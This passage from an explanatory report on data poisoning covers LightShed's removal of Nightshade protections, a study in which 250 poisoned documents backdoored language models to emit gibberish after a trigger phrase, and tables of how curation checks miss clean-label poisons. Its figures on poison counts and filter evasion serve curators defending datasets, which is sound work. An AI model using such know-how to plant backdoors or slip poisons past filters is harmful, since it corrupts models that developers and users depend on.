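LightShed also weakens an argument for Nightshade. Shan and colleagues wrote that if companies learned to detect the altered images, they would leave them out of training, which is what the artists wanted. But a company that can remove the alteration can still train on the picture. The LightShed project page lists 8.8 million downloads for Nightshade and Glaze, a related tool that protects an artist's style, so many people may be relying on protection that a determined company could remove.

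For a curator worried about attackers, the 99.98% result is less reassuring than it looks, because the detector was trained on publicly available tools. Foerster and colleagues report that one network can recognise several of these tools, but an attacker with a private method would not supply training examples.

### Does the number of poisons matter, or their share?

If a fixed number of poisoned examples is enough to compromise a model regardless of dataset size, larger datasets favour the attacker, because a larger crawl gives them more chances to insert that number. Souly and colleagues drew this conclusion for language models. They trained 72 models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, and found that 250 poisoned documents were enough but 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text.

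The study does not settle the question for clean-label images. Each poisoned document contained the trigger followed by gibberish, so anyone who read it would have noticed, and the model was trained directly on the behaviour it was meant to learn. A clean-label poison has to produce its effect indirectly. Clean text also rarely contradicts a backdoor, whereas a dataset with a few poisoned dog images usually contains many normal ones, and these normal images weakened targeted poisons in the tests on image classifiers.

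Nightshade also reports that, in the model trained from scratch, the number of poisoned images needed for 90% success rose in proportion to the number of clean images related to the targeted word, averaging about 2% of that number. The table applies this rate to LAION-Aesthetic, a dataset of 600 million image-text pairs, using Shan and colleagues' estimates of how many images relate to each word.

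| Word | Related images | 2% of them |
|---|---|---|
| Alien | 72,000 | 1,440 |
| Anime | 216,000 | 4,320 |
| Dragon | 624,000 | 12,480 |
| Night | 10.1 million | About 203,000 |

These figures are rough because they extrapolate far beyond a model trained on a million pairs, but they suggest that 100 poisons would achieve little against a generator trained from scratch on the whole set. The pretrained generators had already been trained on an average of nearly a million clean images per concept, and Shan and colleagues found them harder to poison with plainly mislabelled images than the generator trained from scratch. But 200 Nightshade images were enough to poison them, far fewer than 2% of a million. When a company updates a model, recent data probably have more influence than old data, so an attacker would have a better opportunity at each update than during the original training run.

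The way curators balance a dataset can also affect how many poisons an attacker needs. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* reports that the makers of the original CLIP searched for about 500,000 words and phrases and kept at most 20,000 image-text pairs for each. With such a limit, adding new subjects makes the dataset larger but does not add clean images of dogs. If the 2% rate applied to CLIP, which nobody has shown, 400 poisons would be enough for a word with 20,000 pairs, whatever the size of the whole dataset.

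The total size of a dataset, large or small, is a poor guide to how vulnerable it is to poisoning. The success of a backdoor seems to depend mostly on the number of poisoned images, while an attack on a word or a particular photograph probably depends on how many poisoned images there are relative to the clean images related to that word or photograph.

### What the usual checks would catch

The next table separates results of experiments from inferences about how each check works.

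| Check | What it compares | Would a clean-label poison fail? | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human label check | The visible object and the label | Rarely, if the alteration is small | Small tests with people |
| Image-caption similarity | CLIP's features for the picture and its text | Sometimes | Tests on Nightshade |
| Deduplication | Each image and the other images | Probably not, if the base images differ | Inference |
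| Cryptographic hash | The downloaded file and the maintainer's file | Only if the alteration came later | Follows from the method |
| Validation accuracy | Predictions and labels on clean images | Not in most targeted and backdoor attacks | Tests on classifiers |

Image-caption similarity is the main filter for web collections, but it was designed to find wrong captions. Shan and colleagues set such a filter to discard 10% of clean images. It caught 89% of poisons whose captions were plainly false, but only 47% of Nightshade images. Of 300 Nightshade images for a word, 159 would remain, more than the attack needs. Shan and colleagues suggest that the alterations work against the generator's image encoder but carry over poorly to CLIP-like models, which depend more on the overall content of a picture.

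The filter also discards mostly clean images when poisons are rare. If a million images included 1,000 poisons, the filter would, at these rates, discard 470 poisons and 99,900 clean images, so only about one in 200 discarded images would be a poison. Writing new captions for all the images did not help much either. The captioning program usually described an altered picture of a dog as a dog, and the attack's success rate fell by less than 6%.

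Deduplication removes repeated pictures. LAION-5B contained an estimated 700 million of them, so its filters evidently left most repeats in place. Removing them should stop crude attacks that insert the same picture many times, including the one in Carlini and colleagues' training experiment. Deduplication would probably miss clean-label poisons made from 100 different photographs, because they differ from each other about as much as the originals did. It might still catch a poison if the dataset also contains the unaltered original, but it would then have to keep the original and remove the poison.

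Validation accuracy reveals noise added to a whole dataset if the validation images are clean. A curator who sets aside part of the altered collection for validation could miss the noise, because those images would contain similar noise and a network that had learned to rely on it would probably classify them well.
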